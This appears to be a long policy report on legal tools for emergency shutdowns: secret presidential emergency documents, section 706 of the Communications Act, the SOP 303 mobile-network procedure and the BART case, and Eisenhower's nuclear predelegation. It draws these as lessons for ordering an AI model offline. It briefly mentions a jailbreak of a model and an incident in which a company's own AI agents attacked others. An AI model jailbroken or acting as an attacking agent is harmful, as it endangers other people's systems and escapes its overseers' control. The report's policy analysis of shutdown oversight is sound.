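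Later reviews seem to have been slow. OLC had been working on the documents again since the 2012 budget year, but in the 2018 request it wrote only that it had "begun a legal review" to make sure each one reflected current law. It asked for money for 26 lawyers, who also had to check about 190 executive orders and proclamations a year. Reviews this slow might be tolerable for an order on passports, but an AI shutdown order could go out of date much sooner, for example if it named a technical measure that developers had stopped using.

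The released papers contain no sign that the Bush administration told Congress what it was doing, though most of the file is withheld, so it may have done so. No law requires the president to show PEADs to Congress, and the Brennan Center knows of no evidence that the relevant committees have ever seen one. Congress did learn from the Justice Department's budget request that the documents existed, and it paid for lawyers to review them, although its members apparently could not read them.

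### Section 706 and the reach of a communications order

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is dormant, but the Bush papers suggest that officials had prepared orders to use it. During the Second World War, Congress gave the president power to close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming "that there exists a state or threat of war involving the United States". At least one presidential emergency action document (PEAD) on this power seems to have existed before the review, and the Brennan Center reads the records as showing that Bush's officials added three more.

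One of these officials, a member of the National Security Council staff, noted that the power was "very broad". According to another note, it extended beyond the common carriers regulated by the Federal Communications Commission, such as telephone companies.

The text of section 706 can reasonably be read to cover the internet. The Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, including the related facilities and services, and most internet traffic travels by cable for much of its route. The argument against this reading is that Congress was thinking of telephones and telegrams in the 1940s, when closing a station did not stop hospitals, banks and shops from working.

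The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling would strengthen that objection. *In Case of Emergency* (Bower and Roberts, 2026) explains that six justices held that a law on economic emergencies did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Three of them reasoned that Congress has to be very specific when it hands over a power of vast economic or political importance. The power to shut down the national internet would surely qualify. The government would have stronger statutory text than it had for tariffs, since section 706 explicitly mentions closing facilities. It would probably have a good chance of defending an order against a particular cable or exchange used in an attack, but a poor chance with a general shutdown.

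A data centre is a harder case. It sends and receives data, so the government could argue that at least its network equipment is a facility for wire communication. But an AI data centre's main work is computing, and a model can keep running after its connections are cut. If section 706 covered every building with a server and a network connection, it would cover most offices. The more natural reading is that the president could order the lines into a data centre closed, but could not order the machines inside shut down.

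Isolating a model from the outside world could still be valuable, since it would stop the model from attacking anyone else's computers. The Kill Switch Act would mostly not let officials compel network companies to do this. No plan for using section 706 against a data centre is public. The government does have a procedure for mobile phone networks, and courts have ruled on the secrecy of that procedure.

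The trigger would exclude many AI incidents. Nobody suggested in June that the jailbreak of Fable 5 amounted to a threat of war, and in July the attackers were an American company's own agents. A foreign state's AI-assisted attack on the power grid would fit the trigger much better. A president might interpret the words broadly and proclaim a threat of war anyway. Bower and Roberts note that the law is unsettled on whether a president must prove to a court that a declared national emergency is real, and judges might be even more reluctant to question a proclamation about war.

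### The case for secrecy

The Bush library withheld most of the drafts on the grounds that they contained classified national security information and would reveal confidential advice to the president. Both reasons have some merit. An enemy who knew how the government planned to keep working after an attack could try to disrupt those arrangements. Lawyers may also be franker about a draft's weaknesses if they don't expect their comments to be published.

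Defenders can add that a secret draft binds nobody, and that the public can read the order once the president signs it. The second safeguard is weaker than it looks, because one of the early documents stopped production of the Federal Register, where new orders normally appear. Anyone detained under an order would also be unable to read it until after they were detained.

Another argument for secrecy is that it keeps the documents away from people who might misuse them. Miles Taylor, chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security in Trump's first term, makes a version of this argument in Defiance News' *Trump thinks he has ‘doomsday’ powers to steal votes*. Mark Harvey, who once looked after the collection at the National Security Council, described it to Taylor as "the Mad Libs for the most extreme measures of government", after a word game in which players fill in the blanks. According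 to Taylor, career officials worked hard in Trump's last year to keep a political loyalist out of a job with access to the collection. If so, the restriction worked only because a few officials had enough influence over an appointment, and a president who wants to misuse the documents can replace those officials.

The Brennan Center replies that the government can share the orders with Congress and still keep them secret from enemies. The law already requires the executive to report even its most sensitive covert operations to at least some members. It is hard to see why a draft order on detaining Americans should be more secret than a covert operation abroad. The government could also separate the orders' legal claims from operational details that might help an attacker, such as which cables officials would cut. An attacker would gain little from knowing which statute officials would cite.

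### Bills that would show the documents to Congress

Members of both parties have proposed to end this exclusion. The *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), a Senate bill by the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul, had one section on disclosing PEADs to Congress and another on section 706. In September 2025, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and eight colleagues introduced the *Protecting Our Democracy Act* (2025), which also has a disclosure clause. Representative Jamie Raskin introduced a House version with the same clause, *H. R. 8831* (2026), in May 2026. Representative Brendan Boyle's Congressional Power of the Purse Act, H.R. 5220, has a stricter clause (House Budget Committee Democrats, 2025).

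| | Protecting Our Democracy Act | Congressional Power of the Purse Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who would receive the documents | The Senate homeland security committee, the House oversight committee, the judiciary and intelligence committees of both chambers, and any other committee responsible for the subject | The Senate homeland security committee and the House oversight committee |
| Deadline for new or revised documents | 30 days after the approval process ends | 3 days after the approval process ends |
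| Deadline for existing documents | 15 days after the bill becomes law | 15 days after the bill becomes law |
| Help with access | None in the clause | Security clearances for the committees' leaders and chosen staff, and a duty on officials to cooperate |
| What counts | The roughly 56 known documents and similar legal texts | PEADs, and any plan or briefing, even an unwritten one, that changes federal operations when the president declares an emergency |

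Under either bill, Congress would see a document only after the executive had approved it, though still years earlier than it might otherwise. Neither bill would let a committee veto a document, and the disclosure clauses do not require the president to hand over OLC's legal opinion with it. Each House bill has a separate section on publishing OLC opinions, but it covers only those about budget law. The committees would therefore need their own lawyers to judge whether a draft was lawful. If the committees concluded that it was not, secrecy rules would make it hard to tell the public why. They could still question officials in private, withhold money or change the statute the draft relied on.

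An AI shutdown order could fall outside both definitions. The Protecting Our Democracy Act covers texts that officials have labelled as PEADs or designed for an emergency that "disrupts normal governmental or legislative processes". The government was working normally in June when it sent its letter to Anthropic, so a prepared version of that letter would not have been covered. Boyle's wider definition depends on the president declaring an emergency, which export controls do not require. If Congress wants to see AI emergency plans, it should define them by what they would do to a company or a network, whatever officials call them.

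Boyle's bill would also require a declared national emergency before the president could use section 706. Other parts of the bill would end emergency powers of this kind after 45 days unless Congress approved them, which would shift the burden to the president to win a vote. Forty-five days is a long time for a communications shutdown, though, so a court would still need to be able to act sooner.

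Like the Kill Switch Act, these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### The claim that the documents are already in use

In June 2026 the journalist Seymour Hersh claimed that Trump and his aides had put these powers to "widespread use", especially against immigrants. He wrote in *The Secret 'Doomsday Book' That Enables Trump's Abuses of Power* that the documents had been active since Trump took office, with no judicial review. He introduced the claim with a summary of a private study by Joel McCleary, a former aide to President Carter. The summary does not identify or date any document that Trump signed.

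The Brennan Center found in 2022 that no PEAD had ever been leaked, declassified or "deployed". That finding cannot refute Hersh, because it predates Trump's second term. It is also based on the absence of known cases, and an official could copy wording from a PEAD into an ordinary executive order without outsiders noticing.

Even so, the claim is weak. The Justice Department says a signed PEAD is no longer classified, so widespread use should have left orders that people could read. The statement about judicial review also does not match events, since federal courts have ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs and blocked central parts of his March 2025 order on elections.

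Other critics of the president would have every reason to publicise a signed PEAD, but they wrote about the danger as still to come. The Daily Beast's *Ex-Trump Official Sounds Alarm on ‘Doomsday’ Plan White House Can Exploit* reported Taylor's warning in May, and the White House did not respond to its questions. In July Taylor expected Trump to prepare the ground for emergency powers over the midterm elections. In September *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy* (Abramsky, 2026) reported a warning from two Washington insiders about what could happen *if* Trump activated the documents. Hersh may have mistaken ordinary emergency powers, which Trump has used often and openly, for those in the secret collection. Without a signed document, there is no good reason to believe Trump has used one.

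### A draft election order from outside the government

A different emergency draft, with no official standing, has circulated among Trump's supporters since April 2025. Under the 17-page document, Trump would use emergency powers to change how Americans vote. Voters would have to register again in person, officials would count ballots by hand in public, and almost nobody could vote by post. A new White House office would certify election equipment.

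Bower and Roberts traced the draft to a network of activists who dispute the 2020 election result. One activist claimed the group had written about 13 versions. Peter Ticktin, a Florida lawyer who has known Trump since school, said he had emailed the text to the president. Two others said White House lawyers had it, but neither offered proof. Trump denied any involvement when reporters asked.

The draft has basic legal faults. The Constitution lets state legislatures set the rules for congressional elections and lets Congress change them, but it gives the president no role. Declaring an emergency would not give him one, because the National Emergencies Act requires him to name a statute that grants the power he wants to use. The statutes behind the draft concern foreign property and transactions, industrial production for national defence, and the security of federal computer systems. None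 of them gives him power over how states run elections. Some of the activists argued that he did not need a statute once he had evidence of an emergency, but that reading would give presidents unlimited power under a law meant to restrain them.

No official legal review of the draft is known. OLC checks every executive order for form and legality before its release, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*, so its lawyers would presumably have examined the text if Trump had decided to issue it. But they would then have been advising a president who already wanted to sign. An advantage of preparing orders officially is that lawyers review PEADs years earlier, when nobody is waiting for a particular answer.

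No PEAD has had the kind of scrutiny that the activists' draft received. Ticktin gave a copy to the news site Democracy Docket, so Bower and Roberts could compare it with the Constitution and with each statute it cited. They did not need a security clearance to find its faults.

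## The American procedure for shutting down mobile phone networks

Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) lets officials have private mobile phone networks switched off in an emergency and later restored. Unlike the presidential drafts, it is partly public, and a judge has seen the full text. It is the closest older parallel to an order to disconnect an AI service. In both cases, private companies would have to carry out the shutdown, and many people unconnected with the danger would lose a service they rely on.

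### Four tunnels in New York

After the bombings of London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities shut off mobile service in four road tunnels serving New York City because they suspected similar attacks might follow there. They told neither the phone companies nor the public beforehand. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) is an industry-led body that advises the president. According to its *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, the unannounced shutdown caused disorder for government and business just when people most needed their phones.

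NSTAC set up a task force in August 2005 and approved its recommendations in January 2006. NSTAC wanted the government to "speak with one voice" and to send phone companies only decisions it had authenticated. The National Coordinating Center (NCC), a joint government and industry operation in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then drafted SOP 303.

The records disagree slightly about who approved the procedure and when. NSTAC names the National Communications System, then part of DHS, and gives the date as 9 March 2006. James Holzer, the DHS official responsible for information requests, said in a sworn statement reprinted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Appendix* (2014) that DHS's Office of Cybersecurity and Communications approved it on 17 March. In both accounts the approval came from within the executive branch, and neither mentions a legal opinion.

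### How a shutdown would work

Suppose that police find a bomb wired to a phone in a road tunnel. On NSTAC's description, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or the DHS operations centre decides that phone service should stop and contacts the NCC.
2. The NCC checks that the request is genuine and asks a fixed series of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary.
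3. The NCC notifies the phone companies in the area, which switch off the service.
4. Once the NCC determines that the shutdown is no longer needed, it starts a similar process to restore service.

A shutdown can cover a single tunnel or bridge, or an entire metropolitan area.

It is unclear how much of the decision belongs to the NCC. According to NSTAC, the state adviser or DHS decides, but the NCC also asks whether the shutdown is necessary. The first step in the released text, DHS's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303*, is headed "Order Received", which suggests that the NCC is taking an instruction. Checking that a caller really is the state adviser is much easier than telling the adviser that the evidence is too weak. An AI shutdown plan should specify which of these jobs the verifying office has.

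The text also provides for a review every year and after each use. Holzer mentioned only periodic updates to names and contact details, so the reviews may have done more to keep the procedure usable than to check that it was legal.

### Consent in place of a statute

Holzer called SOP 303 a "voluntary process". It sets out how officials and companies carry out a shutdown, but it does not give anyone the power to compel one. Section 706 of the Communications Act could give that power only to the president, not to a state adviser, and only in a war or threat of war. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reads a July 2012 executive order as letting DHS seize private communications facilities, but that order came six years after the procedure, so it cannot have been the procedure's original basis.

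In practice, SOP 303 seems to depend on the phone companies' consent. They have good reason to give it, because the procedure at least tells them when to act and spares them contradictory instructions. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, reported that many of them endorsed it.

Their customers, however, have not consented. A coalition led by Public Knowledge, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued that neither governments nor private companies may lawfully interrupt mobile service. According to CDT, the coalition also concluded that SOP 303 fails to meet the First Amendment's free speech requirements. Bankston (2012), a CDT lawyer, pointed out that a shutdown could silence the lawful speech of millions of people. He found no provision for a court to review a shutdown before or after it happens, or for those affected to receive notice and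 challenge it.

The government could argue that a company acting voluntarily is not under state compulsion, but that argument is weak when the company is responding to an authenticated government request in an emergency. The coalition's complete ban is also hard to accept, because a court would probably tolerate a short shutdown in a tunnel without a hearing first if a bomb there may explode within minutes. Cutting off a whole city for a day would be harder to defend, and urgency does not justify skipping a review afterwards.

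A government could make a similar agreement with AI developers, who would promise to act on verified requests. That would avoid arguments with developers during an emergency, but customers could still sue, as Legion LegalTech did in June.

### The BART shutdown of 2011

On 3 July 2011 a police officer for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, shot and killed a homeless man named Charles Hill. The officer said Hill had attacked him with a knife. Protesters disrupted several stations on 11 July, though nobody was injured. When activists planned another protest for 11 August, BART cut mobile service inside four stations for about three hours.

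BART explained that the organisers had said they would use phones to coordinate and to report where BART police were. It feared dangerous overcrowding on the platforms at rush hour. Mobile service continued outside the stations, and passengers inside still had intercoms and courtesy phones. BART also argued that it had not affected anyone's right to lawful protest, because only staff and ticketed passengers may use the platforms. That argument concerns where people may protest and does not justify preventing ticketed passengers from making ordinary calls.

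In its later *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court, EPIC argued that SOP 303 was in force and should have governed BART's decision. This is doubtful, because the procedure was voluntary and DHS described it as meant for critical emergencies such as phone-triggered bombs. Still, if BART had gone through the NCC, someone outside the transit agency would have asked whether a protest made a shutdown necessary. A voluntary check cannot restrain an operator that can cut the service itself, and the same would be true of an AI developer or a cloud company.

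The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began collecting information within days of the shutdown, Zeman (2011) reported in *FCC to Investigate BART Wireless Shutdown*. On 29 August, Public Knowledge, CDT and others asked the FCC to rule on whether BART had acted legally. CDT's *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling* urged it to make clear, before others copied BART, that local authorities may not turn off wireless networks.

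BART wrote its own rule first, in December, when its board adopted a policy that allows a shutdown only on "strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity" that threatens passengers, and only if the shutdown would substantially reduce the likelihood of that activity. The examples include a phone-activated bomb and a hostage situation, according to The Verge's *Fcc bart cell phone shutdown policy investigation* (2011). An earlier draft had left the decision to the general manager alone. BART announced that the final version requires an operational procedure and prompt reporting of any interruption.

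The ACLU, a civil liberties group that advised BART on the policy, wrote that the board had in effect admitted the August shutdown would not have happened under the new rules. CDT still considered the policy worryingly broad. But it was an improvement, because passengers and judges could now compare any future shutdown with a published trigger.

The FCC's chairman praised the policy and promised guidance that would set a "high bar", according to Next TV's *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions*. The FCC opened a public inquiry in March 2012 with *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions*. Activist groups noted that the replies showed hardly any consensus on when a shutdown is legitimate, according to Next TV's *FCC Warned About Cellphone Interruption Guidance*. The FCC is not known to have ruled on whether BART acted lawfully.

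### EPIC v. Department of Homeland Security

In July 2012 EPIC asked DHS for SOP 303, its list of questions and any instructions for carrying it out. EPIC filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Six weeks later DHS replied that it had found no records. It had searched three management offices, but the directorate that housed the NCC had confused EPIC's request with another one. EPIC sued in February 2013. That spring an administrative judge sent the request back, and staff quickly found the 30-page document in the NCC's files.

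DHS then withheld nearly all of the procedure under two exemptions for law enforcement records. On 12 November 2013, Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington ruled that neither exemption applied and ordered DHS to release everything except personal details.

One exemption protects techniques for "law enforcement investigations or prosecutions". Boasberg held that SOP 303 is a way to prevent crimes rather than investigate them. DHS argued late in the case that stopping an explosion also preserves evidence, but he did not accept that this made a phone shutdown an investigative technique.

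The other exemption applies if releasing a record could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of "any individual". DHS said this covered anyone near a bomb. Boasberg objected that anyone in the United States might one day be near a bomb, and required the department to say with some specificity who would be at risk. He put his order on hold so that the government could appeal, classify the document or ask Congress for a new exemption.

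DHS appealed, and on 10 February 2015 three judges reversed the decision. Their opinion, reprinted in EPIC's *Petition of the Electronic Privacy Information Center for Rehearing En Banc* (2015), relied on the plain meaning of "any individual". Nobody can know who will be passing when a bomb goes off, and Congress had not required agencies to name the people in danger. The judges also accepted Holzer's explanation that someone who knew the verification method could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown. They wrote that "the element of trust takes over" once an agency has given a sufficiently specific sworn statement.

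The appeal court's reading fits the words of the exemption better and avoids an odd result, in which an agency could keep a record secret if it endangered ten known people but not if it endangered thousands of unknown ones. But it also lets agencies withhold most emergency plans. The court expected that the government would "ordinarily" satisfy the exemption for documents such as emergency plans for critical infrastructure. DHS could probably use the same argument to withhold a plan for shutting down an AI service.

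DHS never classified SOP 303, although Mother Jones described it as classified. The department told the court that classification was impractical because it had to share the text with state officials and phone companies. A plan for AI would also be hard to classify, because the developer's staff would need to read it.

The appeals court sent the case back so that Boasberg could decide whether DHS could safely release any parts of the procedure. In July 2015 DHS published a fuller version and gave him a complete copy to read in private. He ruled that DHS did not have to release any more. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

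These rulings settled whether DHS could withhold the text. No judge decided whether a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful, because EPIC had sued for access to a record, not to challenge a shutdown. Boasberg had the full procedure, but his task was to decide which passages the public could see. The appeal judges simply presumed that the NCC knew it had to restore service promptly.

BART's policy suggests that the government could have published more. Holzer argued that bombers could exploit information about when officials use a shutdown, but BART had already announced that it might cut service to stop a phone-activated bomb. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for contact details and verification methods, which an impostor could use. A government could likewise publish the conditions for using an AI shutdown plan and keep the contact details and verification methods secret.

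### Verification, restoration and emergency calls

If an AI developer received an urgent call to take down a model, as Anthropic did in June, a single verification office could confirm that the order was real and spare the developer from reconciling instructions from several agencies. CISA would be a natural choice, since it succeeded the directorate that housed the NCC. But attackers could target that office too, so it would need a backup and a way to confirm orders that does not depend on the affected systems.

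Under SOP 303, the NCC is responsible for starting the restoration of service. Neither the June letter to Anthropic nor the Kill Switch Act has a comparable rule. But NSTAC mentions no time limit on SOP 303 shutdowns, so service would apparently stay off until the NCC decided to restore it. An AI plan would need an expiry clause as well as a rule on who starts the restoration.

The third feature concerns the harm a shutdown does. In 2012 nearly 70 per cent of calls to 911, the American emergency number, came from mobile phones, according to TV Technology's *Public notice seeks comment government interruption of wireless service*. Cutting the network around a bomb could therefore stop injured people from calling an ambulance. Holzer said SOP 303 requires officials to consider this risk whenever they decide whether to shut down a network.

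A government may not know which hospitals or security teams depend on a particular AI model, whereas it is well known that phones carry emergency calls. Before a shutdown, officials would need to list these users and arrange substitutes, as BART did on a small scale with its intercoms.

They would also need a way to limit the shutdown other than by location. A phone company can cut service in one tunnel because the equipment serving it is in a known place. A model's users may be anywhere, so a limited order would depend on what partial restrictions the developer had built.

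## Advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the Cold War

Under SOP 303, an official still has to decide at the time that a network should be shut down. President Eisenhower went further in 1959 by giving a few senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach him. He thus made much of the decision about an irreversible act before anyone could know the facts.

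### What Eisenhower approved

Eisenhower gave advance permission in stages. In April 1956 he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. On 22 May 1957 he approved wider guidelines that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on US forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The guidelines would take effect only after the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved them. This process took until late 1959.

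James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, checked a draft in 1958. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, he pointed out that the draft defined an attack as a major assault posing an immediate and vital threat, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major harbour. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker came from the Soviet bloc or China, and Lay asked whether a Middle Eastern country might be responsible instead. These were good questions about the trigger, but his review compared the draft with earlier policy and was not a legal opinion.

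Eisenhower tightened the wording of the instructions himself. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), he feared that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". The commanders who received authority to use nuclear weapons included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

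A commander could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. That wording comes from the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the partly declassified text that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, prepared for Strategic Air Command. Eisenhower and his staff attached several limits:

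- The commander had to make sure that he was not assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation".
- He could use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity".
- If he acted from a friendly country's territory, he had to respect any agreement with its government.
- He could not pass the authority down to a lower commander without the president's specific approval.
- His authority ended as soon as he could communicate with the president or a successor.

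A February 1957 draft also ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks and required the commander to report any use to the president immediately, according to Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (2020). Under the later instructions for Atlantic Command, the commander had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

The rule on restored communications limited how long each use of the authority could last, but the permission itself had no known end date and outlasted Eisenhower's presidency.

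It was hard to write a safe trigger for using nuclear weapons. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred. Yet under the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a commander who had tried every means of communication and found none working could assume that the country was under attack. A technical failure could also cut off communication without any attack. The government still withholds much of the text around this provision, so the commander may have had to make other checks too.

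### What Kennedy and Johnson changed

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in force, including during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide on retaliation. Fourteen months later he nevertheless recommended an updated version of the instructions, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Johnson approved it on 26 March 1964, with the understanding that it was basically the same as Eisenhower's.

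That September Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, summarised the rules for Johnson:

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
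| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort consistent with preserving his command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

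Commanders thus had more freedom where a mistake would hit only military forces than where it would destroy cities. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that decisions affecting only military forces were much less serious.

On 14 October 1968 Johnson's advisers asked him to narrow the instructions, by then codenamed "Furtherance". The old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing. The advisers wanted commanders to be able to respond against only one country, and on a limited scale, because the attack might be small or accidental. They also wanted commanders to respond to a conventional attack with conventional weapons, where the existing plan called for nuclear ones. A third change would put the instructions into two documents. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called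 the old arrangement "dangerous", according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting*. The military chiefs agreed with the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) explains that the danger had grown because the Soviet Union could now retaliate on a huge scale. An excessive response to a small attack might have brought about the destruction it was meant to deter. It is less clear why the rule on China lasted until 1968. When officials drew up the main nuclear war plan in 1960, General David Shoup, the Marine Corps commandant, had complained that it was "unfair" to attack China if it had done nothing.

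Bundy, the president's adviser, did not mention China as a target in his 1964 summary of the instructions. Either someone widened the instructions after he wrote it, or he left out a country with hundreds of millions of people. Anyone reviewing a pre-authorised plan therefore needs its full text and the operational plans it would trigger.

The process also let through a legal error. At a meeting in March 1964, a military aide said that if the president and vice president were both unavailable, the power would pass to McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

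### What Congress and the public knew

The secrecy was never complete. In 1958 the head of North American air defence told the New York Times that his command could fire a nuclear weapon without the president's specific approval. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command told Congress he had "conditional authority". But outsiders could not see the conditions.

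During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater made an issue of commanders' authority over nuclear weapons. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled their use. Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", and suggested admitting that instructions existed for some special contingencies. Johnson did not correct the record, according to the National Security Archive.

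Eleven years later a House subcommittee asked the Congressional Research Service who could order a nuclear strike. The resulting report, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), could not establish whether any president had delegated the power. The Pentagon had told the Service, "Only the President can authorize the use of our nuclear weapons." That was compatible with delegation, since a president who delegates has authorised the use in advance, but legislators were unlikely to read it that way.

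In November 1977 Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst who had leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, told reporters that Eisenhower had delegated authority to use nuclear weapons and that Kennedy and Johnson had renewed the delegation. The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) also carried his claim that some officers as junior as major had held this authority. The declassified instructions do not support this, but people may form their own idea of rules that few are allowed to read. Ellsberg's example was a major in South Korea who *felt* he could send his 12 nuclear-armed planes into action.

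Documentary proof of the advance permission came only in 1998, nearly four decades after Eisenhower approved the instructions, and the government released most of their text in 2001. An appeals panel had to overrule the agencies that wanted to keep the papers secret. In one set of decisions it overruled them on 81 of 96 documents, including three on delegation.

It is unknown whether any such permission survives. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes current policy as "sole authority", under which only the president can order nuclear use. The Defense Department restated this policy in 2024. But officials used similar words in 1964, while the delegation was in force, so the wording alone does not rule out a delegation today.

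### False activation and failure to act

Feaver and Geers describe an "always-never dilemma", in which political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off by accident or without authority. Delegation helps with the first aim, because killing the president no longer prevents a response. But it makes the second harder, because a commander who may act alone must have everything he needs to issue a valid launch order. His subordinates could not tell an unauthorised order from a proper one.

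An example with invented figures shows how the balance can shift. Suppose a commander guards against bombers. Each year, while the president is unreachable, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm. A real attack does 1,000 units of harm if the commander cannot respond and 400 if he can. A mistaken nuclear response does 500 units.

Without delegation, the expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit a year. With delegation, suppose that the commander always responds to a real attack and mistakes 5 per cent of false alarms for real attacks. The expected harm is then (0.001 × 400) + (0.01 × 0.05 × 500) = 0.65 units a year, so delegation is better.

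| Arrangement | Chance he responds to a real attack | Chance a false alarm deceives him | False alarms per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0% | 0% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Moderate checks | 100% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Loose checks | 100% | 20% | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Moderate checks, more false alarms | 100% | 5% | 0.03 | 1.15 |
| Very strict checks | 50% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.75 |

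If the other figures stay the same as with moderate checks, delegation does more harm than good once more than 12 per cent of false alarms deceive the commander. Tightening the checks helps only up to a point, because very strict checks nearly eliminate mistaken responses but make the commander miss half the real attacks, so the total rises again.

Nobody knew the real probabilities, and officials disagreed about the reliability of the warning systems they depended on. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that in 1979 William Odom, on President Carter's security staff, objected to a plan to launch missiles on electronic warning of an attack because he did not think the warning systems were good enough.

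The example also leaves out deterrence. An enemy who knows that killing the president will not prevent retaliation has less reason to try. But the enemy has to know about or at least suspect the delegation, and Johnson's public denial made that less likely. Making the permission public would have helped both deterrence and oversight, although publishing the exact conditions might have helped an enemy defeat the system.

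### Whether a president may delegate the decision

The Congressional Research Service concluded that a president could delegate the use of nuclear weapons "virtually without limitation". Presidents have always let commanders choose tactics and weapons, and the Service found no rule in the Constitution or in statute that treats nuclear weapons differently. A federal law requires presidents to put delegations in writing and publish them in the Federal Register, which nobody did with the nuclear instructions. The Service argued that the president also has a separate power as commander in chief, which Congress probably cannot make conditional on publication.

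That reply is convincing for a secret war plan, but even if Congress cannot demand publication, it might still be able to set conditions or require a confidential report. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, argues that Congress can write rules for how a president decides on nuclear use, as it has for covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance. He wants these rules in a statute because a president can waive self-imposed limits such as Eisenhower's. He also mentions Elaine Scarry, a professor of English who rejects the whole system of nuclear command as unconstitutional. Hers is a minority view, and it would make a president's own order unconstitutional as well as a delegated one.

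Presidents cannot delegate powers they do not have. In NTI's *Risky Business*, the legal expert DeRosa bases the power to order nuclear retaliation on a Supreme Court ruling that a president may act in self-defence without first asking Congress. That ruling supports Eisenhower's instructions for responding to a nuclear attack. It gives less support to a nuclear response to a conventional assault overseas, which the instructions also allowed. The 1968 revision ended that permission, which removed some legal doubt as well as danger.

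It is harder to say whether a conditional order given years earlier counts as a decision based on the facts. Feaver and Geers argue that advance instructions take the place of the orders the president would presumably have given, which keeps the commander's act within the legal chain of command. They consider this sounder than letting command pass automatically from one officer to the next.

The objection is that advance permission relies on a presumption about what the president would decide. Nobody can assume that Johnson, if asked on the day, would have attacked China in response to a Soviet strike, and in 1968 he readily agreed that commanders should not have to do so. The law article *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* warns that delegates may not carry out the president's intentions, and that delegation below the defence secretary moves control of war from civilians to soldiers.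 It also finds that presidents may not know of every delegation in force.

The better view is that the president lawfully decided who could act and within what limits, and that the commander would have decided on the facts whether to strike. The law of armed conflict forbids unnecessary or disproportionate force, and nobody in 1959 could have judged necessity or proportionality for an attack in 1968. A commander who relied on the instructions would have had authority to act, but would still have had to show that the strike was lawful.

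Lawyers can check only part of this in advance. Rudesill cites a proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman that the defence secretary and the attorney general should confirm a launch order and its legality. That would be a valuable check on a president acting in haste, but it would be useless if Washington had been destroyed, the situation for which Eisenhower delegated his authority. Lawyers would therefore have to examine instructions for that situation beforehand, and again whenever the war plans changed.

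### Delegating the power to stop an AI system

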